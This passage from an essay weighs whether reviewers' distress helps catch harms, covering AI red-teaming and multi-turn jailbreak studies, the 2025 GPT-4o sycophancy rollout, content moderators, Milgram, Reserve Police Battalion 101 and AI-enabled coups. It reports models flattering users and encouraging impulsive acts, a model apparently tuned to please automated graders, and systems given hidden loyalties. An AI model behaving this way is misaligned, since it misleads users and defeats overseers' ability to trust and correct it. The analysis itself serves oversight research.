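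This replaces humans in both thinking of the question and recognising what is wrong with the answer. Software can generate questions at enormous scale, but the questions may lack variety. When the researchers rewarded the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies, most of one version's questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The classifier detects only harms that resemble its examples, so a new kind of harm could appear in a thousand replies and be missed every time.

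Developers also automated the labelling of answers, partly to protect people. Before that, workers typically read two answers from a model and chose the less harmful one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of principles instead. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit them. It then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and the researchers used those comparisons for further training. In *Claude's Constitution* (2023), Anthropic listed exposure to disturbing outputs among the drawbacks of human feedback, along with cost and the difficulty of scaling it up.

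The method reduced distressing work more for the people who judged answers than for those who wrote prompts to provoke harmful ones. Anthropic's researchers still used about 42,000 human-written prompts of this kind, along with about 140,000 written by a model. They also had to choose the principles for judging answers in advance. A human labeller could be disturbed by an answer that no principle covers, but a labeller who can only choose answer A or answer B has no way to report it.

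### Who breaks more models?

Studies that compare people with automated red-teaming mostly count successful attacks, and their results conflict. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people attack models over several turns of conversation. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reportedly stopped over 90% of automated attacks. But the automated attacks had only one turn, so the comparison partly measures the value of a longer conversation, which software can now hold too.

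*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 214,000 attempts to solve 30 hacking challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but only about 5% of the participants used automation, and they may already have been more skilled. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster.

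Neither study helps much in judging the value of distress. The attackers knew what counted as success before they started, so they didn't have to recognise a harm that nobody had described. To test that ability, researchers would have to give people and software the same model with an undisclosed fault and no list of what to look for. Something close to this test happened by accident at OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update

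In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review. Before each release, OpenAI runs the model through sets of test questions and checks it for safety. It also runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".

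OpenAI's update generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said that the release was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed.

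The testers' reaction was unease, not distress. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any single reply horrified them.

The A/B test recorded human feelings too, and those feelings favoured the faulty model because people enjoy agreement. The testers' advantage was that they knew OpenAI's written standards for the model's behaviour well and judged whether the model met them, rather than whether it pleased them.

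They also relied less on the kind of feedback used in training than the A/B test did. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it thinks this probably contributed to the sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the test was poorly suited to reveal that the training had gone wrong.

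Automated graders can create the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He describes most user feedback as negative. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, users in 2026 noticed a problem that the graders missed and that users had missed in 2025.

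### How often was the unease mistaken?

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its measurements over the vibe checks. That is easy to say in hindsight, now that the testers' unease has proved right. To judge whether OpenAI should have trusted that unease beforehand, we would need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that were fine.

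Suppose five of a company's 50 updates have a serious fault, and its testers feel uneasy about four of those five. If they also feel uneasy about five of the 45 good updates, four of the nine updates they feel uneasy about are faulty. If they instead feel uneasy about 30 of the good ones, only four of 34 are faulty, or 12%, which is barely above the 10% rate among all updates.

OpenAI's account of April 2025 doesn't show how often testers' unease about an update turns out to be a false alarm. No one has published that figure, and companies have little reason to write about an update that felt odd to somebody but caused no trouble. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so even its own records might cover too few updates to give a reliable rate. Some unease may also be a dislike of change, since testers who know the old version well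 will notice a different tone whether or not it does harm.

Even if most such warnings are false alarms, checking them can take little time. A few days spent asking testers for examples, and then measuring how often the model agreed with people who were wrong, might have shown whether the testers' vague impression was right.

### Judging research proposals

Safety research also requires judgements that are hard to score, such as which project a researcher should spend the next six months on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt strongly confident. The models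 had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs, a guesser could easily score ten points higher or lower. Most of the models were therefore indistinguishable from guessers, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on more general tests.

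These results support a human advantage that owes little to distress, since research proposals aren't distressing to read. They don't support trusting first impressions, because the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% after the researchers had to give each other reasons and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements, and to 77% when the close calls were also dropped. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

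TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. A model with better judgement would lose points wherever it differed from them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to an outside standard by comparing AI proposals with papers that researchers published the following year. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals lower than the papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Published papers are a selected group, so the comparison somewhat favours them, but it suggests that a reviewer who judges by polish will overrate machine-written work.

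People don't have a general advantage in judgement over software, since Meta's software already finds more sexual solicitation than its reviewers do. A company can find out where its reviewers still help only by testing them on the particular decision they make and checking whether they catch errors that its software misses.

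## When does unease lead someone to object, and when is the objection heard?

A reviewer who notices something the software missed makes a difference only if they object and somebody acts on the objection. OpenAI's testers said the GPT-4o update felt off, and the company released it anyway. The analyst who saw that the building at Minab had changed left a note in a system that didn't reach the commanders. Other people don't object at all and carry on with work that plainly horrifies them.

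### Milgram's participants

In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to test a "learner" in another room and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the shocks in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on. In the best-known version, the learner complained about his heart, screamed and finally fell silent, and 26 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts.

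Milgram's first report describes participants sweating, trembling, stuttering and digging their fingernails into their flesh. Some said they wanted to stop and then pressed the next switch. Their distress was strong and, given what they had been told, warranted, but most of them continued despite it.

Milgram ran more than twenty variations. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) includes these results:

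| Variation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, screaming | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant has to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |
| Somebody else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |

Bringing the victim within reach roughly halved obedience, which supports the idea that seeing harm restrains people. But two colleagues who refused reduced obedience even more, without making the victim any easier to see. They may have shown participants that stopping was possible, or made it embarrassing to continue. The groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain.

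The Dublin Review of Books points out that obedience in Milgram's experiments was highest in a group version, where the participant only helped with the memory test while another person gave the shocks. An officer who approves one step of a strike that others carry out is in a similar position.

Critics have asked whether participants believed the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Gina Perry concludes that participants used common sense to judge whether the set-up was real, according to PsyPost (2019). If so, concern for the victim restrained people more than the 26 of 40 who gave the maximum shock in Milgram's best-known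 experiment would suggest.

The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient people believed this to a similar degree. They also ask why anyone would be so upset by shocks they knew to be fake. But people in the virtual-reality version of the experiment knew the shocks were fake and were still stressed. Participants' later accounts can't settle the matter either, because someone who has just obeyed to the end has an obvious reason to say they saw through the deception.

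Recordings of the sessions suggest that some of the distress came out in other ways. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings against the five steps that participants had to follow for each shock. Participants who went to the end broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, while those who quit had broken it in 30.6% before they stopped. The obedient participants' most common violation was reading the next question over the learner's screams, so he couldn't have heard it.

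Part of this gap may exist because the obedient participants stayed for the later stages, when the protests had grown louder and everyone was making more of these mistakes. Kaposi and Sumeghy also can't tell whether stress caused the mistakes. If it did, a distressed reviewer might hurry and skip steps instead of objecting, and a manager would probably blame carelessness.

### A battalion that could say no

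*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) recounts how Milgram's work shaped social scientists' explanations of why ordinary Germans took part in the Holocaust. But some of the killers, unlike Milgram's participants, were explicitly offered the chance to step aside.

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning draws mainly on 1960s interrogations of members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 to reconstruct what the battalion did in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942, it had orders to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the village of Józefów, most of them women, children and old people. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told the men in tears that any of the older ones who didn't feel up to the task could step out.

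About a dozen of the nearly 500 men opted out before the shooting began. Others asked for different duties or slipped away once it had started. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot got out of it in one way or another. The rest kept shooting, though many were shaken and drank heavily that night.

The men who refused suffered no serious punishment. Most had said they were too weak to kill, rather than that the killing was wrong, which let them leave without accusing the others. Distress therefore got some men out of the killing but put no pressure on the battalion to stop. By the end of 1943, its men had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced at least 45,000 onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

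Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), thought the men killed because they hated Jews, and that what upset them at Józefów was the gore. Browning puts more weight on conformity and pressure from comrades, but he too describes the revulsion as largely physical. This matters for the signal argument because a man who is only sickened by blood, unlike one who thinks the killing is wrong, would be content with a cleaner method.

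The SS looked for killing methods that would distress its men less. In August 1941, Himmler watched a shooting near Minsk with Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, a senior SS commander, who said after the war that he had then warned Himmler about the state of the shooters. After that, Himmler asked for other methods. By the end of the year, the SS was using vans that pumped exhaust fumes into a sealed compartment. Battalion 101's work changed as well. At its next massacre, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting, and the battalion increasingly cleared ghettos and loaded trains. Browning thinks the men found this easier to bear.

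The changes show that commanders saw the killers' distress as an obstacle and worked to reduce it, but not that distress would otherwise have stopped the killing. German units and their helpers kept shooting Jews throughout the war, and killed well over a million that way. Gas also offered speed and secrecy, and the Nazi state had already used it on psychiatric patients in Germany in 1940, before the mass shootings in the Soviet Union began. Bach-Zelewski's account may also be self-serving. The vans didn't spare all the men involved either, since an SS inspector reported in 1942 that unloading the bodies was harming those who did it.

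The history shows that an organisation can respond to its members' distress by making the work easier to bear while continuing to do what distressed them. Nothing a social media company does to make moderation bearable is morally comparable to that history.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI staff had read some of her conversations with ChatGPT.

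The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar wrote about scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and employees who read them were alarmed. About a dozen staff debated what to do. Some took the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account.

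OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The company reported users to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others, and it hadn't found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name.

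Plaintiffs in thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any role. In the complaint Bond quotes, the plaintiffs make the allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

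Outsiders may soon be able to judge whether the staff's alarm was justified. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge in California ordered most of the logs released on 8 December. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed.

By all accounts, OpenAI accepted part of the objection and agreed that the posts were bad enough for a ban. But some staff wanted to call the police, and the company's rule for doing so required signs of an imminent attack. A worrying user who hasn't named a target or a date gives few such signs. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company needs human reviewers because software may miss intent or nuance, but in June 2025 its rule for calling the police gave little weight to reviewers' inferences about intent.

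OpenAI has since changed that rule. O'Leary's letter says that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the company can report a user even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact and said it would get better at spotting banned users who return. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town (Fortune, 2026).

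A looser rule mainly lowers the threshold for calling the police. Suppose reviewers worry about 1,000 accounts in a year, and five belong to people who will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, reviewers might report 50 accounts, including two of the five. Under a looser one, they might report 400, including four. The looser rule gives the police two more chances to prevent an attack, but it also means reporting 348 more people who would have hurt nobody. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

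The case is public because Van Rootselaar went on to kill. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its staff have urged the company to report users who then did nothing. Solomon said OpenAI would recheck old cases under the new rule, which could help show how often this has happened, but the company didn't specifically confirm the recheck, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

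It is also unclear what a report from OpenAI would have achieved. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report might have led to one more visit, or it might have given the police information that changed how they saw the earlier ones.

Kwon said that people on these teams know they may make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives. If the Journal's account is right, some of the people most likely to be troubled by this decision had argued against it. Distress can make those responsible for a harm bear some of its burden only if the people who make the decision are the ones who feel distressed.

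### Moderators who went public

Moderators who have objected publicly have mostly objected to what the work was doing to them. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor, sued Facebook in 2018, saying the job had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, which covered more than 10,000 moderators. It also agreed to mute videos by default and show them in black and white.

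The complaint about distress led to money and to measures that shielded moderators from the content, but it gave them no more say over what stayed online. Later experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that viewing content in greyscale may not have made them feel much better.

Moderators' objections have sometimes led to job losses without changing the work. Daniel Motaung, a moderator in Nairobi for Meta's contractor Samasource, tried to organise colleagues over pay and conditions in 2019, and Samasource dismissed him. He spoke to TIME in 2022 and then sued Meta and Samasource. The following year, Samasource stopped moderating for Meta and laid off its moderators, many of whom also sued. In Florida, former moderators broke confidentiality agreements in 2019 to tell the journalist Casey Newton about their work at Cognizant, another contractor. Within months, Cognizant announced that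 it would stop moderating for Facebook. A moderator who saw either case could reasonably conclude that going public might end everyone's job.

Confidentiality agreements can protect the private messages moderators see and help keep abusers from learning exactly how a company enforces its rules. But a broad agreement also stops a moderator from telling a journalist or researcher that a policy keeps producing bad decisions. Some OpenAI employees complained anonymously to regulators that their agreements discouraged staff from reporting violations of securities law, according to Compliance Week's *All OpenAI articles*.

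Quotas discourage smaller objections. A moderator in India working at 19 seconds per item falls about nine items behind by spending three minutes explaining why a decision seems wrong. If a company scores moderators on how often they agree with an auditor, the objection may also count as an error. These moderators will tend to apply the rule and move on, so a company can't treat a lack of objections as evidence that its moderators see nothing wrong.

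### Can a workforce that refuses stop its leaders?

People can also object to those in charge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may no longer need them. The group could build systems that are openly loyal to it, hide such loyalties in systems that look neutral, or keep the most powerful systems for itself.

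Refusals have mattered in real coups. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Something other than pity may have stopped them. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly try to end up on the same side as everyone else, because they fear a civil war within the army. On that view, whether they refuse depends largely on what they think other soldiers will do. Milgram's participants were also far more likely to refuse when they saw others refuse.

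A few refusals protect people only if the refusers are hard to replace or others join them. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, each of whom is 90% likely to obey and decides independently. If a single refusal is enough to stop the order, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being carried out. If the leaders can manage without 20 of the 100, that chance rises to more than 99%. At Józefów, Trapp could easily manage without the men who stepped out.

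Machines change this calculation because copies of one model will mostly obey or refuse together. The worry is that they will obey, since models followed dishonest instructions more readily than people did in experiments by Köbis and colleagues. But people often comply too, and developers could train models to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems not to help with coups and having outsiders check for hidden loyalties. A developer can test a model's refusals thousands of times in advance, which an army can't do with its soldiers, and nobody can pressure a model by threatening its family. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal from every copy at once.

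A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 tested the effect of a supplier's refusal. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the military began moving to other suppliers. Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, notes that all this took nine days and that the military's use of AI never fully stopped.

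Anthropic's refusal succeeded in that the company kept its limits, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses elsewhere, because Anthropic, like the men who stepped out at Józefów, was replaceable. If the other leading suppliers had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own models or force the companies to comply.

Kim thinks instead that people who work with an AI system every day may become too attached to keep it switched off, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could refuse partly because he wasn't one of them. Kim's evidence is a survey of 301 American adults and a study that followed 234 students in Singapore, in which habitual use predicted growing attachment to AI. Neither study tested whether attached people refuse to switch a system off. The Pentagon also found AI useful, which is a simpler reason to keep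 using it.

This argument for keeping people in the chain of command doesn't depend much on distress. A soldier may refuse because an order is illegal or because a coup looks likely to fail, and a well-designed model could refuse without feeling anything. Distress matters most when an order is cruel but lawful, because a person may have no other reason to refuse it and a developer may not have trained the model to refuse it.

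### What effective objectors had

During the My Lai massacre in March 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw soldiers killing unarmed Vietnamese villagers. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. He then reported the killing to his superiors, and a commander ordered it to stop, but by then several hundred people were dead.

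Thompson was horrified, as were many people at Józefów, but he also had a helicopter under his command, two crewmen who backed him and a superior he could report to. But he had no protection. Many fellow soldiers and members of the public treated him as a traitor, and the army did not give him a medal for what he had done until 1998.

Objecting often takes far less courage for nurses. At the Brazilian hospital that Gentil and colleagues studied, a nurse worried about a patient knew whom to call, and the emergency team came without waiting for an abnormal reading. OpenAI staff also knew whom to tell, but those people could turn them down, and nobody outside the company would hear of it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them.

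We can't tell from these cases how much each condition contributes, because they differ in too many other ways. Milgram's variations are better suited to that, and they suggest that seeing others refuse made people more likely to refuse than anything that made the victim more vivid. The men at Józefów had Trapp's permission to refuse, but almost all of them stayed in line. Browning thinks many were afraid of looking weak and of leaving the shooting to their comrades. Permission to refuse without punishment is evidently not enough if everyone else carries on.

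This suggests that automation has a drawback even when it doesn't change how a case looks or feels. If a company hands most of its review to software and keeps one person to approve the rest, that person no longer has colleagues who see the same cases and might object with them.

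## Can the information be kept while the people are spared?

If distress matters only because it helps people find errors, an employer can spare its reviewers that distress by finding the errors some other way. But some philosophers think that whoever makes a grave decision ought to feel its weight, even when the decision is right. If they are correct, sparing the decision-maker that feeling is a loss in itself, however well software finds the errors.

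### Who should bear the moral cost?

Hereth and Evans (2023), in *Make Them Rare or Make Them Care*, imagine an autonomous weapon that destroys a military target and kills five civilians as a side effect. The weapon has no moral emotions, so the civilians and the people who loved them bear the whole moral burden. Hereth and Evans consider this unjust, because those responsible for an unjust harm ought to share its burden. They conclude that armies must either build weapons capable of moral emotions or limit their use of autonomous weapons. Weapons with emotions could themselves suffer in war, which would defeat much of the purpose of sending machines. If armies limit their use of autonomous weapons, more soldiers could die.

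But an officer who feels terrible about the five civilians doesn't reduce their families' suffering, so sharing the burden this way adds to the total. Hereth and Evans need another reason to want the officer to feel guilty. Perhaps a guilty officer will be more careful next time, but that is a claim about restraint, which researchers could test. Or perhaps the officer owes the families some recognition of what they have lost.

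Christine Susienka develops a similar idea in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, mainly about judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people they make decisions about. She writes that deciding someone's future "ought not leave us cold", and argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who treats him as a moral equal and takes responsibility for the sentence. If the judge only reads out a sentence that software produced, nobody has done this, even if human experts would have chosen the same sentence.

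Susienka doubts that letting a person override the software would be enough, because people rarely do so and may end up mainly taking the blame for a system they only partly control. She concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that someone whose country has a history of biased courts might prefer a machine. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

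Very little moderation fits her description. A moderator usually has no relationship with the person in the video and can hardly give them much recognition in 19 seconds. Her argument is stronger for rarer decisions about an identifiable person, such as whether to report a user to the police.

John Danaher comes close to the opposite view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option violates a real obligation, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may feel guilty either way, and others may blame them unfairly. Handing the choice to somebody else only moves the burden. One of Danaher's examples is Facebook's moderators, who suffer so that other people don't have to see the worst posts. A machine could make the choice without suffering, and he thinks we should sometimes accept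 that nobody is then responsible for the result.

He adds that the machine must be reliable, that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions, and that companies may call a choice tragic to escape blame.

Danaher's argument applies to less of content moderation than his example suggests. Removing a beheading video posted for entertainment is horrible but not tragic, because nobody has an obligation to leave it up. The case for automating that decision is that watching the video hurts people. Deciding whether to remove footage of a war crime is closer to a tragic choice, since removing it may hide evidence and leaving it up may degrade the dead.

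Moral cost-sharing gives even less reason to keep moderators distressed, because they didn't cause the harm. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports that moderators for Meta's contractor in Kenya have described poverty wages as well as trauma. If the people who profit from a platform ought to feel some of the harm it spreads, paying moderators poverty wages to feel it doesn't meet that obligation.

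### What moderators ask for

In June 2025, an international alliance of moderators' unions published eight demands to technology companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025). The most specific demand would limit exposure to the worst material to one hour a day and five hours a week, with regular rotation to milder work. The alliance also wants companies to abolish quotas for such material, let moderators leave a queue they find traumatic without penalty, and offer support for at least two years after they leave the job. Other demands concern pay, contracts, training, migrant workers and the right to organise.

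In Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*, a Filipino moderator said that people credit moderators with keeping children safe online, "but we are not protected enough". The contractor Telus said it already met the demands, and Meta said it audits whether its contractors provide the required on-site support (TimesLIVE, 2025).

None of the eight demands is for more say over which posts stay up or for software to replace moderators. UNI argues that software can't replace human judgement. Meta's test results weaken that argument for some kinds of content, and a union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs. Still, the demands suggest that the moderators behind them want to keep doing the work with less harm to themselves.

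Pressing such demands can be risky. After moderators took an earlier list of demands to the German parliament in 2023, Telus suspended one of them for breaching his confidentiality agreement, according to Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union*. The company reinstated him after his union went to court.

UNI's interviews also show how a protection can be formally available but fail to protect moderators. Moderators said they turned off blurring because it kept them from labelling images precisely enough, which lowered their performance scores. Experiments suggest that blurring and greyscale may not have relieved much of their distress anyway. Two moderators said they could switch off the worst content, but then often received few or no tasks and no pay for that time.

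### Exposure limits and rotation

UNI supports its one-hour limit by analogy with other jobs. Some Canadian police and paramedic services, for example, rotate staff out of homicide or child abuse work after a set time. UNI doesn't cite a trial showing that moderators under such a limit stay healthier or judge content better.

A limit also spreads the material across more people. If ten moderators each view it for four hours a day, a one-hour limit means the same work takes 40 moderators. If harm rises in proportion to hours, total harm stays the same. The limit reduces total harm only if the fourth hour does more damage than the first. The surveys have produced conflicting results on whether more exposure goes with worse symptoms, so they can't show whether later hours do more damage.

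The limit might change little for many moderators. If disturbing material is 5% of 1,500 items a day, at 19 seconds each, a moderator spends about 24 minutes a day on it. The limit matters more for people in specialist queues. UNI describes a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit content to one worker, apparently because that worker was the best at it.

Rotating moderators would reduce the strain on them and might slow habituation, but it could also put less experienced people on difficult cases. Nurses' worry became more accurate with experience, and moderators' unease might too if the company gave them useful feedback. An employer could test rotation by introducing it first in randomly chosen teams, then comparing their moderators' health and the errors they catch with those in the other teams.

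### Checking a random sample

A company that lets software make every decision can still have people check a random sample. If 0.1% of the software's decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one error is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors they see, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.9994ⁿ.

| Random checks | Chance that the sample includes an error | Chance that reviewers catch one |
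|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 95% |

Reviewers would see little distressing material this way. If 5% of the decisions involve disturbing material, 5,000 checks would include about 250 disturbing items, or ten for each member of a team of 25. Reviewers could also take their time, since at three minutes per check the whole sample would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

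Software that makes a million decisions a day at this error rate gets 1,000 of them wrong, and reviewers checking 5,000 decisions would catch only about three of those errors. The sample is meant to estimate how often the software errs and to reveal kinds of error that nobody was looking for. But a mistake that affects one decision in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 5,000 checks. A company can improve those odds by checking more decisions where the software has had little training, such as posts in smaller languages.

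Reviewers will also raise false alarms. If they object to 5% of the correct decisions, they will raise about 250 false alarms alongside the three real errors, so somebody has to recheck everything they flag. Assuming that reviewers catch 60% of errors may also be optimistic, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

Planting known errors in the sample helps with the last problem because it makes errors less rare and lets the company measure how many its reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find six real ones among 10,000 decisions. The software probably made about ten errors, a rate of 0.1%. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

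Random checks suit reversible decisions. A company can restore a wrongly deleted post a week later, but an army that checks one strike in a thousand afterward can't help the people a mistaken strike has killed. In targeting, random checks can measure how well the checks before each strike work, but they can't replace those earlier checks.

### A separate place for unease

A moderator who can only choose "keep" or "remove" can't report that a permitted video seems wrong. The review form could include a second field where moderators can record unease without explaining it. Moderators would still decide by the policy, so unease alone wouldn't get a post removed.

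Rechecks could then show which moderators' unease is worth following. The company could also look for clusters of marks. If 200 moderators mark the same kind of permitted video in a month, the company may be missing a rule. This is the most direct way to preserve unease about wrongs that no rule yet describes.

The best evidence for it is the hospital research on nurses' worry, which may not apply to moderators because they get much less feedback.

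A compulsory two-second rating on every item would take up 50 minutes of a 1,500-item shift. If moderators instead pressed a button only when uneasy, about 5% of the time, it would take two and a half minutes. Managers would also have to keep these responses out of performance scores, or moderators would soon learn which answer was safest. Reviewers might also come to press the button instead of objecting, and so approve items they ought to stop.

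### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who give their own answer before seeing the machine's should be less swayed by it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think for themselves, including one that asked for their answer first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply explaining its advice, though people liked the most effective ones least. In the simulated drone task, however, people answered first and still usually changed their answer when the robot's was different.

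An organisation can get more from this design by keeping each reviewer's first answer and sending every disagreement to another person. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers initially object to 60 of the wrong ones. If they then withdrew their objections as often as the students in the drone task reversed their answers, which was 58% of the time, they would still object to only about 25 of those errors. If the system keeps first answers, a second reviewer sees all 60, along with several hundred false alarms.

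This does not spare the reviewer, who has to look at the whole case without help. So it makes most sense for the random sample, where exposure is low, and for decisions like strikes, where a mistake is irreversible.

Neither design guarantees that human review is worthwhile. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* argues that people who oversee AI in research ethics can add new problems, including over-reliance and models that learn to produce whatever reviewers approve of. Its remedies include calibration drills for reviewers and debates between opposing arguments, each with drawbacks. A company should therefore test whether its reviewers improve the result before exposing them to distressing material.

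### Showing cases to the people who set policy

The people who write a platform's rules mostly see harm as numbers and summaries. They could regularly look at some raw cases, including posts the company wrongly removed or wrongly left up. Susienka gives a reason for this that doesn't depend on distress. People who apply a law to a particular person must keep asking whether it is a good law, even when they apply it correctly. Rule-writers who see only removal rates have fewer occasions to ask this about their own rules.

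This option also comes closest to sharing the distress fairly, because some of it falls on people who can change the rule. A policy director who looked at 20 disturbing cases a week would see about 1,000 a year, compared with perhaps 17,000 for a moderator.

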